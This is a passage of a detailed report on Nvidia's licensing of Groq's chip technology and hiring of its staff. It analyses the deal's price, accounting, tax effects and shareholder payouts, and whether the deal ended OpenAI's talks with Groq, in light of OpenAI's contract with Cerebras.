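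To compete with current chips, AMD would have to adapt that design to a newer manufacturing process, which would be hard without the LPU's designers. A change to the circuits can alter how many clock cycles an operation takes, and the compiler then has to change too, because it relies on a fixed schedule. New engineers could find the existing timings in the files, but they would be less likely to learn which alternatives the original team had tried and why it rejected them.

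Nvidia's own patents could be another obstacle. Groq can license only what it owns, so AMD's license would not cover anything the former Groq engineers had patented since joining Nvidia. If AMD solved a problem the same way those engineers had, it might need Nvidia's permission.

In a letter from Senator Warren's office, the senators similarly argued that the hires greatly reduced the license's value to other companies, because Groq would innovate more slowly and fall behind in chip design. Techzine expected Groq to effectively disappear from the AI chip market. Nvidia's accounting lends some support to the senators' argument. Nvidia attributed most of the deal's value to goodwill, chiefly the workforce and the technology's future development, and much less to the existing technology.

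The license would still be worth something. AMD's own experienced chip designers could study the files and Groq's two published papers. AMD could also try to hire the former Groq engineers away from Nvidia. California, where Nvidia has its headquarters, does not enforce most noncompete agreements, but AMD would probably have to compensate the engineers for the Nvidia stock they gave up. A startup that already had its own SRAM chip and compiler might not need any Groq engineers. It would benefit from a license mainly as protection from a patent suit by Groq.

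As far as outsiders can tell, the license is non-exclusive, so Groq is legally free to license its design to other companies. But Groq can no longer offer them what Nvidia got, which was the design together with many of the people who knew how to develop it. Groq itself needs no license and kept some of its staff, yet it now plans to deploy Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX racks, according to Downing. It may have decided that buying racks was cheaper or quicker than developing another chip, which would be sensible after losing most of its chip designers.

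## What the $20 billion consisted of

Nvidia agreed to pay Groq $17 billion, a figure auditors have checked. The two former Groq engineers who are suing over the deal allege that the other $3 billion of the reported price was Nvidia stock for Groq employees who moved to Nvidia. Their allegation fits the other evidence.

### The parts of the price

The $20 billion figure came from Alex Davis of Disruptive, who gave it to CNBC on the day of the announcement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq* (2025). In *Why Nvidia Struck a $20 Billion Megadeal with Groq*, Ma, Kruppa and colleagues also wrote that Nvidia would pay about $20 billion for the license. Four days after the announcement, Axios called the figure accurate, citing people close to the deal. In March 2026, Warren and Blumenthal still wrote that Nvidia would pay Groq the full $20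 billion.

Nvidia reported a lower total in its accounts for the year to January 25, 2026. It paid $13.0 billion at closing and owed another $4 billion within a year. The $4 billion includes imputed interest, which is the part of a deferred payment that accounting rules treat as interest even if the contract doesn't mention any. Nvidia valued the debt at $3.92 billion in January, so about $80 million of the $4 billion was interest that had not yet accrued.

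The figure for the remaining $3 billion comes from the complaint that Joshua Rubin and Benjamin Serebrin filed in Delaware. *Groq遭起诉* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, summarizes CNBC and Financial Times reports on the complaint. The plaintiffs divide the $20 billion into $17 billion for all Groq's shareholders and $3 billion in Nvidia stock that vests over time. Kwon gives the same split and adds that the stock went to some executives as well as other staff.

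Nvidia would have left such stock out of the $17 billion even if the plaintiffs are right. Accounting rules treat stock that an employee must stay to earn as pay for future work, so the employer records it as an expense over the vesting period. Nvidia reports only a company-wide total for stock awards. That total was $9.4 billion in the year to January 2026 and about $8.0 billion in the following quarter, so either figure could include $3 billion of awards to Groq's staff.

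The $17 billion and $3 billion add up to exactly the reported price. That supports the plaintiffs' $3 billion figure, unless they calculated it by subtracting Nvidia's $17 billion from the $20 billion reported in the press.

| Part of the price | Amount | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to Groq at closing | $13.0 billion | Nvidia's audited accounts |
| Payments to Groq within a year, including interest | $4 billion | Nvidia's audited accounts |
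| Nvidia stock for Groq staff who moved | about $3 billion | Shareholders' complaint, as the press reported it |
| Total | about $20 billion | Davis, and Axios's sources |

### What Nvidia had paid by mid-2026

Nvidia paid most of the $4 billion in mid-2026. It owed $3,957 million on April 26, according to its *Form 10-Q*, the quarterly report that US-listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). That was $36 million more than in January, probably because of three months' interest. By July 26 it owed $986 million. These quarterly figures are unaudited, unlike the annual accounts.

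Nvidia's cash flow statement for the half-year lists a payment of $2,944 million to Groq. With interest, the payment was probably $3 billion, which would leave $1 billion to pay at the end of the year. The $986 million owed in July would grow to about $1 billion by late December at the same rate of interest. Nvidia can easily afford the last installment, as it reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to late October.

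Nvidia can still revise the values in its accounts until late December 2026, because a buyer has up to a year after an acquisition to correct its first estimates. Its goodwill, which includes most of the Groq price, rose by $293 million in the first half of the year. Nvidia attributed the first $62 million of this increase to acquisitions and did not mention a revision of the Groq values in its note on goodwill for either quarter. Even if the whole increase came from Groq, it would change the Groq goodwill by only 2%.

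*Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Huang resigned before Nvidia announced its results on November 17, 2026. *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (AiSeek, 2026) mentions an SEC investigation of Nvidia's accounting. Neither of these later events has a known connection with the Groq figures.

### Goodwill and technology

Nvidia recorded two assets in return for the money, $2.5 billion of developed technology and $14.4 billion of goodwill. Their $16.9 billion total equals the $13.0 billion paid at closing plus the $3.9 billion at which Nvidia valued the debt. Goodwill, which is what remains of a purchase price after the buyer has valued everything it can identify separately, makes up about 85% of the total.

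Nvidia valued the technology at its "cost to recreate". Under this method, a valuer estimates what a competent team would spend to develop the same technology from scratch, including salaries, test chips, software tools and overheads. The valuer may add a return on the money tied up during the work, and subtracts an amount if the technology is partly out of date.

Investors had put about $3.3 billion into Groq since 2016, according to Axios. The company must have spent some of that on data centers and sales, so $2.5 billion is a plausible cost for redoing the engineering.

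But a technology can be worth far more to a particular buyer than it would cost to recreate. A new team starting in December 2025 would probably have needed years to produce a working chip and compiler, whereas Nvidia had racks based on Groq's technology in full production by August 2026. If Nvidia had valued the technology by its expected income, the figure might have been much higher and goodwill correspondingly lower.

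The accounts therefore don't show that Nvidia paid 85% of the price for people. The goodwill came mainly from the workforce and the technology's future development, and Nvidia gave no separate figures for the two. It could not have listed the workforce as a separate asset, because accounting rules require the value of a trained team to be included in goodwill when a company acquires a business.

Writing off the technology over five years costs Nvidia about $0.5 billion a year. That is more than half of the $923 million it expected to write off on all its intangible assets in the year to January 2027, but less than half a percent of its $120 billion profit for the year before. Goodwill stays on the balance sheet at full value unless an annual test shows that it has lost value. Groq accounts for more than two thirds of the goodwill Nvidia had in January 2026, so a failed product line could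 lead to a large write-down.

### Why a license produced goodwill

A buyer can record goodwill only if it has acquired a business. Under US accounting rules, a business can take any legal form, but it must have inputs, such as technology, and a process, such as the work of an organized team, that helps turn them into products.

Nvidia first had to apply a screening test. If substantially all the value lies in one asset or a group of similar assets, the buyer has acquired assets rather than a business. Accountants often take "substantially all" to mean about 90%. Groq's technology made up only about 15% of the value Nvidia recorded, so the test did not rule out that Nvidia had acquired a business. A design team and the rights to use its designs can then count as a business, even if the buyer purchases no shares.

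If Nvidia had bought the same license and hired nobody, it would have acquired only an asset, so it would have recorded no goodwill and written off the whole cost over the life of the license. Writing off $16.9 billion over five years would have meant a charge of almost $3.4 billion a year, nearly seven times the present one.

The way Nvidia classified the technology also shows that it accounted for the deal as an acquisition. Its accounts have a line for "patents and licensed technology", but in January 2026 that line was only $528 million before write-offs, too little to include Groq's $2.5 billion of technology. Nvidia must have put the technology under "acquisition-related intangible assets", which rose from $2.9 billion to $5.7 billion during the year.

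Nvidia's accounting does not settle whether the deal was legally an acquisition. Accounting rules are meant to give investors a consistent picture of what a company owns and earns, while competition law is concerned with a deal's effect on a market. The Delaware case depends on what Groq gave up, regardless of how Nvidia recorded the deal. The accounts also do not contradict Huang's statement that Nvidia was not acquiring Groq "as a company", because a business in the accounting sense can be just one part of a company. But opponents of the deal can cite the accounts as evidence. They make it harder for Nvidia to describe the deal as an ordinary license, because they treat what it obtained as a business and name the workforce as a main part of the value.

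### The tax bill

The license created a tax bill for Groq that a purchase of its shares would have avoided. In a share purchase, the buyer pays the shareholders, who owe tax on their gains, and the company owes no tax on the sale. In this deal the $17 billion went to Groq and counts as its taxable income, as 金融界 reported. Groq has to pay corporate tax before it can distribute the rest, and shareholders may then owe tax on what they receive.

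The federal corporate tax rate is 21%, so the tax on $17 billion is about $3.6 billion, close to the roughly $3.5 billion that the plaintiffs say the license structure cost. State taxes would increase Groq's actual bill, and losses from earlier years would reduce it. But even if Groq had lost all $3.3 billion it had raised and could deduct every dollar, it would save only about $0.7 billion.

The effect on shareholders depends on their own taxes. In a share purchase, an early employee who paid almost nothing for shares and owes the top federal rate of 23.8% on the gain would keep about $76 of every $100 Nvidia paid. Under the license, Groq first pays $21 in tax, and the employee would keep about $60 of the remaining $79 if taxed at the same rate. A tax-exempt investor, such as a university endowment, would keep the full $100 in a share purchase and $79 under the license.

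Nvidia gained from the same structure because its goodwill from the deal is tax deductible, which it normally would not be in a share purchase. US tax law generally spreads the deduction evenly over 15 years. For $14.4 billion of goodwill, that is $0.96 billion a year, which at a 21% tax rate saves Nvidia about $0.2 billion a year and $3.0 billion in total. Discounted at 5% a year, the savings are worth about $2.1 billion today, or about $2.5 billion if Nvidia can deduct the technology in the same way.

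So the license structure probably cost the two sides together $1 billion to $1.5 billion more in federal corporate tax than a share purchase would have, well under the plaintiffs' $3.5 billion. Groq bore the cost and Nvidia got the savings, though Nvidia may have agreed to a higher price in return. The plaintiffs' figure measures what shareholders lost only if Nvidia would have paid the same $17 billion for their shares, and Nvidia might have offered less without the deduction. The companies accepted the higher joint tax bill, which suggests that they had other reasons for choosing a license.

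### Who was paid

Groq had never arranged a sale in which its employees or investors could turn their shares into cash, according to Axios. Some of them had held shares since the company's early years. The Nvidia deal paid the different groups on different terms:

| Group | For vested shares | In addition |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Cash | – |
| Most staff who moved to Nvidia | Cash | Nvidia stock, vesting over time, for unvested Groq shares |
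| About 50 of those who moved | Cash | Cash for unvested shares too |
| Staff who stayed at Groq | Cash | A financial interest in the continuing company |
| Former staff who kept their shares | Cash | – |

Startups usually make new employees wait a year before any of their shares vest, a rule known as a cliff. Groq dropped the rule for everyone with less than a year at the company, whether they left or stayed, so that recent hires also got some cash at once.

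Rubin and Serebrin belong to the last group. They left Groq before the deal but still held shares. Like the investors, they had a claim to part of the $17 billion but not to any of the Nvidia stock. Both argue that some shareholders were underpaid.

If Nvidia did give $3 billion in stock to the 150 to 200 engineers in Kwon's count, they received an average of $15 million to $20 million. Individual amounts must vary widely, since a founder or senior engineer usually holds far more shares than a recent hire. Other employees may also have received some of the stock, which would lower the average.

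Most shareholders were to receive about 85% of their money at once, 10% in the middle of 2026 and the rest at the end of that year. Nvidia paid Groq more slowly, with about 76% at closing. Groq could still pay shareholders on schedule if it set aside part of the total for tax. With $3.6 billion reserved, it would have $13.4 billion to distribute. The initial 85% would then be $11.4 billion, less than the $13.0 billion Groq had already received.

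How much shareholders received per share is less clear. Axios's sources said the payments were "tied to" the $20 billion valuation. If unvested shares made up $3 billion of that, the vested shares were worth $17 billion, exactly what Nvidia owed Groq. But Groq could not pay out the full $17 billion and the tax on it without adding billions of its own money. Holders of vested shares may therefore have received only about 79% of their shares' value at that valuation in cash, while staff who moved got Nvidia stock for their unvested shares at the full valuation. That stock carried other risks, such as a fall in Nvidia's share price.

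Recent investors more than doubled their money, even after tax. Those who put in $750 million in September 2025, about three months before the deal, did so at a valuation of $6.9 billion and owned almost 11% of Groq. At $20 billion their shares were worth nearly $2.2 billion, or about $1.7 billion if Groq's tax came out of the payment. An investor from the August 2024 round, which valued Groq at $2.8 billion, would have made about six times the original stake before tax, or five times after it. These multiples ignore any shares Groq issued to employees between the rounds.

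### The price against earlier valuations

The $20 billion was nearly three times the September valuation, but only about 43% more than the roughly $14 billion that Reuters reported from later funding discussions. The $14 billion figure is probably better evidence of Groq's market value in December because it is more recent. But it reflects investor interest rather than a completed funding round, and the terms might have changed before anyone signed.

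If Groq paid $3.6 billion in tax, about $16.4 billion was left for shareholders and employees, including the $3 billion in Nvidia stock. That reduces the premium over the $14 billion valuation to 17%. However, the Nvidia deal paid existing shareholders mostly in cash, while a funding round at $14 billion would have raised the value of their shares on paper and given them no cash unless they sold some.

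Groq's shareholders also kept the company, including its cloud business and patents. The valuations of $6.9 billion and $14 billion covered everything Groq had, but the $20 billion did not, so the premium was somewhat higher than these comparisons suggest. In August 2026 Groq announced that it was raising $350 million, with Nvidia planning to take part, according to the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal. Groq's need for new money suggests that it had distributed most of what Nvidia paid.

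Groq was in a stronger position than earlier startups that made license-and-hire deals, in which a large company licenses a startup's technology and hires its key staff. A company with other sources of money can hold out for a better price. According to ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, Groq was a mature company in its tenth year, with growing momentum and reportedly no plans to sell. ProMarket also noted that Groq's September valuation was higher than the combined valuations of three such startups, Character, Inflection and Adept.

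Nvidia could also afford to pay more than a financial investor. An investor who bought into Groq at $14 billion would have depended on Groq's own sales for a return, while Nvidia could use the technology in systems it sells to its existing customers. Nvidia's market value had reached $5 trillion two months before the deal, so the $20 billion would pay off if the technology and the team raised that value by 0.4%.

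## OpenAI's talks with Groq and the report that the deal ended them

Groq's shareholders profited from the Nvidia deal, but the company may have lost the chance to supply OpenAI, one of the world's biggest buyers of computing power. On February 2, 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had been negotiating with Groq and that the deal ended the talks. The article cited eight unnamed people familiar with the matter, but only one of them said the deal had ended the talks.

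| Claim in the Reuters article | Sources |
|---|---|
| OpenAI was unsatisfied with some of Nvidia's latest chips and had sought alternatives since 2025 | Eight |
| OpenAI was dissatisfied with the speed of Nvidia's hardware on certain tasks, such as software development | Seven |
| OpenAI had discussed faster chips with startups including Cerebras and Groq | Two |
| OpenAI needed new hardware for about 10% of its future inference computing | One |
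| OpenAI's staff blamed Nvidia's GPUs for some of the weakness of Codex, its coding product | One |
| Nvidia's deal with Groq "shut down" OpenAI's talks | One |
| Nvidia had approached Cerebras and Groq about a possible acquisition | Several, number not given |

Reuters did not say where these people worked, so the claim that the deal ended the talks is hard to weigh. Someone who took part in the negotiations would know why they ended, but an investor might only have heard the reason from others or inferred it from the timing.

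The parts of the article that outsiders can now check have proved mostly accurate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly confirmed that coding customers want speed, and the head of Cerebras has since described OpenAI's interest in fast chips during 2025. However, the sources called the Groq deal all-cash, which leaves out the Nvidia stock that Groq's staff reportedly received. The article's record makes its claim about the talks more believable, but that claim still comes from one person.

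Other outlets soon repeated the claim less cautiously. The Decoder's *OpenAI's dissatisfaction with Nvidia chips sparked Cerebras deal* stated as fact that the license had ended OpenAI's negotiations, and heise online wrote that Nvidia had preempted OpenAI. The Decoder also described Nvidia's approach to Cerebras as an acquisition offer, going further than Reuters. TrendForce's *OpenAI Reportedly Discontent With NVIDIA GPUs for Inference; Groq, Cerebras Gain Attention* mentioned the talks but left out the claim about how they ended. All three relied on Reuters, so they add no independent evidence.

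### Why OpenAI wanted faster chips

OpenAI's fairly narrow complaint concerned software development and AI that communicates with other software, according to seven of the sources. Short delays add up over the many steps in such work. Burke (2026), in *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*, reported that Sean Lie, the chief technology officer of Cerebras, made this point about coding agents and said coding had "completely transformed the importance of speed".

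One source told Reuters that the problem was particularly visible in Codex, which OpenAI was marketing aggressively at the time. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Nvidia's chips were not running Codex quickly enough and that long waits frustrated users, in a passage Lockwood quotes in notes on Groq's hardware. The two news organizations may have spoken to some of the same people.

Altman's remarks are better evidence because he made them on the record. In a call with reporters on January 30, he said customers using OpenAI's coding models would "put a big premium on speed for coding work". He named OpenAI's recent contract with Cerebras as one way to meet that demand, and added that speed mattered less to casual ChatGPT users.

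This fits the estimate that fast chips would eventually provide about 10% of OpenAI's inference computing. Heise online took the estimate to mean that OpenAI would reserve these chips for customers who pay well for the quickest answers, while Nvidia could continue to supply most of the rest. The figure comes from a single source and is dated only "in the future", but it suggests that OpenAI wanted to add to its GPUs rather than replace them.

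### How the companies replied

Nvidia told Reuters that customers kept choosing it for inference because it offered "the best performance and total cost of ownership at scale". Its only comment on Groq was that the startup's intellectual property was highly complementary to Nvidia's product plans. Two days before the article appeared, Huang dismissed an earlier report of tension with OpenAI as "nonsense" and said Nvidia planned a huge investment in the company.

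A company spokesperson said that Nvidia powered most of OpenAI's inference and delivered the best performance per dollar. This is compatible with the complaint about speed. Large batches lower the cost per token but slow the output for each user, so OpenAI could be happy with the cost and still find the answers too slow for Codex.

In response to the rumors, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI loved working with Nvidia, which made "the best AI chips in the world", and hoped to remain a "gigantic customer" for a long time. He added that he didn't understand where "all this madness" was coming from.

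None of these replies confirmed or denied that OpenAI had negotiated with Groq. Groq and Cerebras both declined to comment. Companies rarely discuss contracts they have not signed, so their silence is weak evidence either way. OpenAI and Nvidia also had a reason to play down any quarrel, because they were still negotiating Nvidia's investment.

### Were OpenAI and Groq negotiating?

Nvidia's deal "shut down" the talks only if OpenAI and Groq were negotiating for computing power, the talks stopped, and the deal was the reason.

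The evidence that OpenAI and Groq were negotiating is reasonably good. Two sources told Reuters that OpenAI had discussed faster chips with startups including Groq. In the same article, Reuters also cited "people familiar with the discussions", who may be the same two sources, as saying that Groq held talks with OpenAI about a deal to provide computing power.

Liu (2026) reported in *We Almost Didn't Do It*, a Forbes article based partly on an interview with Ross, that Groq had been talking with additional big customers before the Nvidia deal. This is consistent with the reported OpenAI talks, but Ross did not name the customers, and many companies besides OpenAI would fit the description.

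It is much less clear how far the talks had progressed. Reuters gave no starting date, quantity or price, and did not mention a draft contract. The phrase "discussed working with" could describe a few meetings or months of detailed bargaining. If the talks had barely begun, the deal ended a possible sale rather than an imminent one.

### Did the talks stop?

Only one source has said that the deal ended the talks, but the circumstances support the claim. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, in a passage that Wccftech quotes, that OpenAI had agreed to become one of the largest customers for a new Nvidia processor based on Groq's technology. SiliconANGLE (2026) added that OpenAI reportedly wanted the chip for Codex, which had drawn complaints about its speed. Once OpenAI could get LPU technology from Nvidia, it had less reason to keep negotiating with Groq.

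Reuters did not report when the talks ended. The dates of the surrounding events have become clearer since then, mainly through interviews and the documents Cerebras filed before selling its shares to the public:

- Mid-2025: Altman calls Cerebras about fast inference, and OpenAI's engineers begin testing its chips.
- November 26, 2025: OpenAI and Cerebras agree on a term sheet, a short document that sets out the main terms before the lawyers write the contract.
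- Around the start of December: Ross asks Huang for permission to buy about 100,000 Nvidia GPUs. Huang calls back three days later and proposes a deal.
- December 24: Groq announces Nvidia's license. On the same day, OpenAI and Cerebras sign their contract.
- January 14, 2026: OpenAI and Cerebras announce the contract.

The first two dates come from Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, as summarized in Podcast Digest's *The Story Behind Cerebras' $63 Billion IPO*. Feldman also gave December 24 as the date of the contract, and The Information found the same date in securities filings. Cerebras said in its prospectus that it entered into the agreement in December 2025.

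The account of Ross's calls with Huang comes from Liu. In another interview, which The AI Corner summarized, Ross said the idea first came up in a call "about three weeks before money was in the bank". The two versions are close enough to place that call in early December, give or take a week.

OpenAI therefore settled the main terms with Cerebras about a week before Nvidia proposed its deal to Groq, if both chief executives remember correctly. In that case, Nvidia's deal with Groq was not the reason OpenAI turned to Cerebras. OpenAI may have already made its choice, and its talks with Groq may have been fading, by the time Huang called Ross.

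Nvidia's license with Groq and OpenAI's deal with Cerebras were both signed on December 24, so the timing alone doesn't show which one ended OpenAI's talks with Groq. If the talks stopped in the last week of December, an outsider could have attributed that to Nvidia's license, which was in the news, without knowing that OpenAI had just signed with Cerebras. Reuters's source may have had better information than that.

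### How a non-exclusive license could end the talks

The license's announced terms did not prevent Groq from selling to OpenAI. Groq may have privately promised Nvidia not to serve certain customers, but no evidence of such a promise has emerged. If the deal ended the talks without one, it probably did so by making Groq a less attractive supplier. Reuters did not explain how the deal ended the talks, so any explanation is inference.

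The loss of the chip designers is the most convincing reason. A buyer as large as OpenAI plans its computing years ahead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's contract with Cerebras provides for construction in stages through 2028. In that time a supplier would normally release at least one new chip, and the customer would want some assurance that the chip will arrive and be competitive.

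Groq could hardly have given that assurance after December 24. It was still selling the design it had described in 2020. Ross told Liu that its second-generation chip was late and had not yet reached volume production. After the deal, the engineers skipped that chip because adapting it to Nvidia's systems would have taken as long as starting on a third generation. The third-generation chip went into Nvidia's own racks. A long contract with Groq would have left OpenAI relying on an old chip from a company that had lost most of the people who could design a better one.

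Groq's turn to cloud services explains less about why the talks ended. Reuters wrote that Groq was now focusing on cloud-based software because Nvidia had hired away its chip designers. But the talks with OpenAI concerned computing power, which cloud companies sell, and Cerebras also runs its machines for OpenAI in data centers it operates itself. Groq did not give up on large customers either. According to Ross, it continued to support its Saudi customers. In June 2026 it confirmed that it was raising $650 million to rebuild as an inference cloud (Dina, 2026, *Groq's $650M raise rebuilds it after Nvidia*). Still, a cloud company needs chips, and an order from OpenAI would probably have required far more of them than Groq had.

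The talks could also have stalled simply because Ross and Madra left. Top executives usually lead negotiations of this size, and Ross credits Madra with getting the Nvidia deal done. If the two also handled the talks with OpenAI, Edwards would have had to take over an unfinished negotiation while rebuilding the company. That would explain a pause, but not why the talks did not resume later.

Finally, OpenAI could wait for Nvidia's version of Groq's chip. Heise online concluded that an agreement with Groq no longer made sense for OpenAI because Nvidia had the license and much of the design team. This is the outlet's judgment, but the later report that OpenAI would buy the Nvidia chip supports it.

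### Whether the Cerebras contract ended them instead

The main rival explanation is that OpenAI no longer needed Groq because it had Cerebras. OpenAI's contract with Cerebras covers 750 megawatts of computing capacity. If fast chips are to provide 10% of OpenAI's inference, and if electrical power is a rough guide to computing power, 750 megawatts would be enough until OpenAI's total inference capacity reached 7.5 gigawatts. For comparison, OpenAI's agreement with AMD covers six gigawatts over five years. Cerebras alone could plausibly have met OpenAI's need for fast chips for a long time.

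Cerebras was also more than three times as fast as Groq at running OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. A customer that wanted speed above all would have chosen Cerebras, unless Groq was much cheaper or could deliver sooner.

OpenAI may have kept talking to Groq mainly to strengthen its negotiating position with Cerebras, though nothing published shows this. Large buyers often negotiate with a second supplier because the first will offer better terms if it fears losing the order. If OpenAI was doing the same, the talks would have lost their purpose when it signed with Cerebras on December 24, regardless of what Nvidia did that day.

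But the contract did not require OpenAI to buy only from Cerebras. Cerebras warned investors that OpenAI might buy more of its computing from competitors. The exclusivity terms described in the prospectus restrict Cerebras, which may not sell certain products and services to named competitors of OpenAI. OpenAI also had reasons to want a second supplier. Cerebras had never run data centers on anything close to the scale it had promised, as Burke pointed out, and OpenAI was already buying GPUs from both Nvidia and AMD.

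OpenAI later committed to Nvidia's Groq-based chip, which suggests that it still wanted more fast computing after signing with Cerebras and that Cerebras had not made Groq unnecessary. But OpenAI may have agreed to buy the chip partly because Nvidia was about to invest billions in OpenAI.

The Cerebras contract probably made Groq less important to OpenAI, while the Nvidia deal removed most of what was left to negotiate. The source could therefore be right that the Nvidia deal ended the talks, but still omit much of the reason they ended.

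### The investment talks and Groq's limited supply

OpenAI signed with AMD in October and with Cerebras in December, while it was still negotiating Nvidia's proposed $100 billion investment. These deals do not fit well with another possible reason for dropping Groq, that OpenAI wanted to avoid offending an investor. Since it was willing to annoy Nvidia twice, it had little reason to hold back over Groq, which was smaller than AMD or Cerebras.

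OpenAI's search for other chips may have complicated Nvidia's investment in the company. One person told Reuters that changes in OpenAI's product plans had altered the kind of computing it needed and slowed the talks with Nvidia. Huang later said that Nvidia's contribution would be "nothing like" $100 billion, according to heise online. Nvidia ended up with a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

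Groq's small size is a more serious obstacle. Two sources told Liu that its annual revenue was close to $100 million around the time of the deal, far below even the lowered forecast of $500 million. Cerebras reported revenue of $510 million for 2025 and had built large systems for G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates. Groq said it lacked the data center capacity to serve its existing customers.

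To match the 750 megawatts in the Cerebras contract, Groq would have needed about four million first-generation LPUs, or some 56,000 racks. That assumes an average of 185 watts per chip and leaves out power for servers and cooling. Groq would presumably have supplied much less, but even a tenth as much would have required about 400,000 chips.

But a customer can help a small supplier grow. OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion under their contract, and Aramco Digital, a subsidiary of Saudi Arabia's state oil company, was to pay for the data center that would house Groq's chips. So limited supply might have made an agreement with OpenAI smaller or slower without ruling it out. Supply was also limited before the talks began, so it does little to explain why they would have stopped in December.

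Groq's attempt to buy GPUs shows how large its plans were. Liu estimated that 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would have cost billions of dollars. Even $1 billion would have been ten times Groq's annual revenue, so Groq must have expected money from investors or a very large customer. That customer could have been OpenAI, although neither Liu nor Ross connected the attempted purchase to OpenAI. If so, Groq needed Nvidia's cooperation to serve OpenAI, and Huang could have blocked the plan by declining to sell.

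### What Nvidia wanted

Even if the deal ended the talks, Nvidia may not have intended to end them, or even known about them. Reuters wrote that Nvidia approached the makers of SRAM-heavy chips as OpenAI was making its reservations clear, but did not report that Nvidia had heard about Groq's negotiations or acted because of them.

Ross says Groq approached Nvidia, hoping to buy GPUs and combine them with LPUs, and Huang responded with a much larger proposal. The AI Corner reports that Groq had been working on that combination before the call. Reuters's sources said instead that Nvidia approached Groq about an acquisition. Both accounts can be true if the sources meant Huang's return call. But if Nvidia had approached Groq earlier in 2025, Ross is wrong about when the idea of a deal first came up.

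Ross is not a neutral source. He is now Nvidia's chief software architect, and Liu estimates that he received about $950 million in cash after taxes. His account, in which the two chip designs simply worked well together, suits his employer. But he also recalled Huang saying, "We should probably move really fast." Huang may have feared that OpenAI or another company would make a deal with Groq first, or he may just have wanted the product soon.

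Nvidia has publicly given a technical reason for the deal. Huang said at a conference that Groq on its own had "a very hard time addressing the mainstream part of AI factories" but would not need to address it when combined with Nvidia. Chip industry executives told Reuters that the hiring looked like an effort to strengthen Nvidia's range of technology. The Decoder's *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal is really about blocking Google's TPU momentum* presented the deal as a response to Google's chips, and Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, also saw pressure from Google behind Nvidia's interest in a dedicated inference chip.

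Feldman's explanation is the one most closely related to the OpenAI talks. According to Burke, he told the Wall Street Journal that Nvidia "didn't want to lose the fast inference business at OpenAI" and that Cerebras had taken it. Feldman negotiated with OpenAI himself and, if Reuters is right, also turned Nvidia down, so he may know more than most outsiders. But he was promoting his company shortly before it went public, and his remark was about OpenAI's business in general rather than its talks with Groq.

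His remark is consistent with two motives. Nvidia may have wanted Groq's technology so that it could offer OpenAI a faster chip and keep its business, which would be ordinary competition for a customer even if it ended OpenAI's talks with Groq. Or Nvidia may have wanted to prevent OpenAI from buying fast chips from anyone else, which would be an attempt to remove a competitor.

Nvidia's later conduct fits the first motive better. It announced a product based on Groq's technology within three months and found a buyer in OpenAI. A company that only wanted to eliminate Groq as a rival could have shelved the design. But Nvidia could have both used the technology and welcomed the loss of a rival. Internal messages would be better evidence, and the Justice Department may obtain some through its formal request to Nvidia.

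If Nvidia wanted to keep fast chips from OpenAI, the deal with Groq was not enough, because OpenAI signed with Cerebras the same day. Nvidia would have needed both startups, and according to Reuters it approached both. That could point to a plan to buy up OpenAI's alternatives, but a company that only wanted an SRAM chip would also have approached several makers and made a deal with one that agreed. Reuters did not say whether Nvidia approached Cerebras before or after OpenAI's term sheet of November 26. Knowing this would help show which explanation is right.

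## What OpenAI bought instead

OpenAI got its first fast chips from Cerebras, under the contract the two companies signed on the day Nvidia licensed Groq's technology. Two months later, OpenAI turned to Nvidia for much more inference capacity and reportedly agreed to buy a new Nvidia chip based on Groq's design.

### The Cerebras contract

OpenAI and Cerebras announced their contract on January 14, 2026. OpenAI (2026) said it would provide 750 megawatts of "ultra low-latency AI compute" and make OpenAI's AI respond much faster. Cerebras is to install the machines in stages through 2028 and run them for OpenAI. According to Cerebras (2026), their teams had met frequently since 2017, so OpenAI did not have to rush to find a new supplier when it lost Groq.

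Neither company gave a price. People familiar with the contract told Bloomberg that it was worth more than $10 billion. When Cerebras filed to go public in April, the reported figure was more than $20 billion. OpenAI probably had not enlarged its order, although Claw Times, a news site that drew on CNBC's reporting, called this an expanded relationship. The capacity was still 750 megawatts, and in its May prospectus Cerebras gave $20 billion as the value of the deal announced in January. Bloomberg's sources may have given a low figure. At $20 billion, the deal costs OpenAI about $27 million per megawatt.

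Claw Times also listed several other terms:

- Cerebras makes 250 megawatts available in each year from 2026 to 2028.
- OpenAI has an option to buy another 1.25 gigawatts through 2030.
- OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion in January at 6% annual interest, to build data center infrastructure.
- OpenAI received warrants, which are rights to buy shares on terms fixed in advance, for up to 33.4 million nonvoting Cerebras shares. They vest in full only if OpenAI buys 2 gigawatts.

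The 750 megawatts and the option add up to 2 gigawatts, so OpenAI gets all the warrants only if it uses the whole option. The warrants work like a volume discount. At the $185 price at which Cerebras went public, 33.4 million shares were worth $6.2 billion, minus whatever OpenAI must pay to exercise the warrants. If all 2 gigawatts cost as much per megawatt as the first 750, OpenAI would pay about $53 billion and get back up to 12% of it in shares. By December 4 the share price had fallen to $105.36, which reduced the maximum discount to 7%.

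In the prospectus, Cerebras told investors that failing to meet its obligations to OpenAI would harm its business, and explained why it might not meet them. Its cloud business was new and needed a lot of data center space and capital, and it bought nearly all its manufacturing through purchase orders that didn't guarantee any volume. The share sale raised $5.55 billion before costs, which helps with the capital but wouldn't solve a shortage of wafers.

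Cerebras's revenue suggests that OpenAI had received only a small part of the capacity by late 2026. *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras* (Prior, 2026) reported that OpenAI accounted for 34% of Cerebras's third-quarter revenue and that analysts expected revenue of about $950 million for the full year. If OpenAI's share was the same all year, it bought about $320 million of computing, less than 2% of the contract's value. At the contract's average price, 250 megawatts would bring in about $1.3 billion a year, even if the payments were spread over five years of service. Analysts expected Cerebras's revenue to triple in 2027, so most of the machines were probably not running yet.

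### OpenAI's models on Cerebras chips

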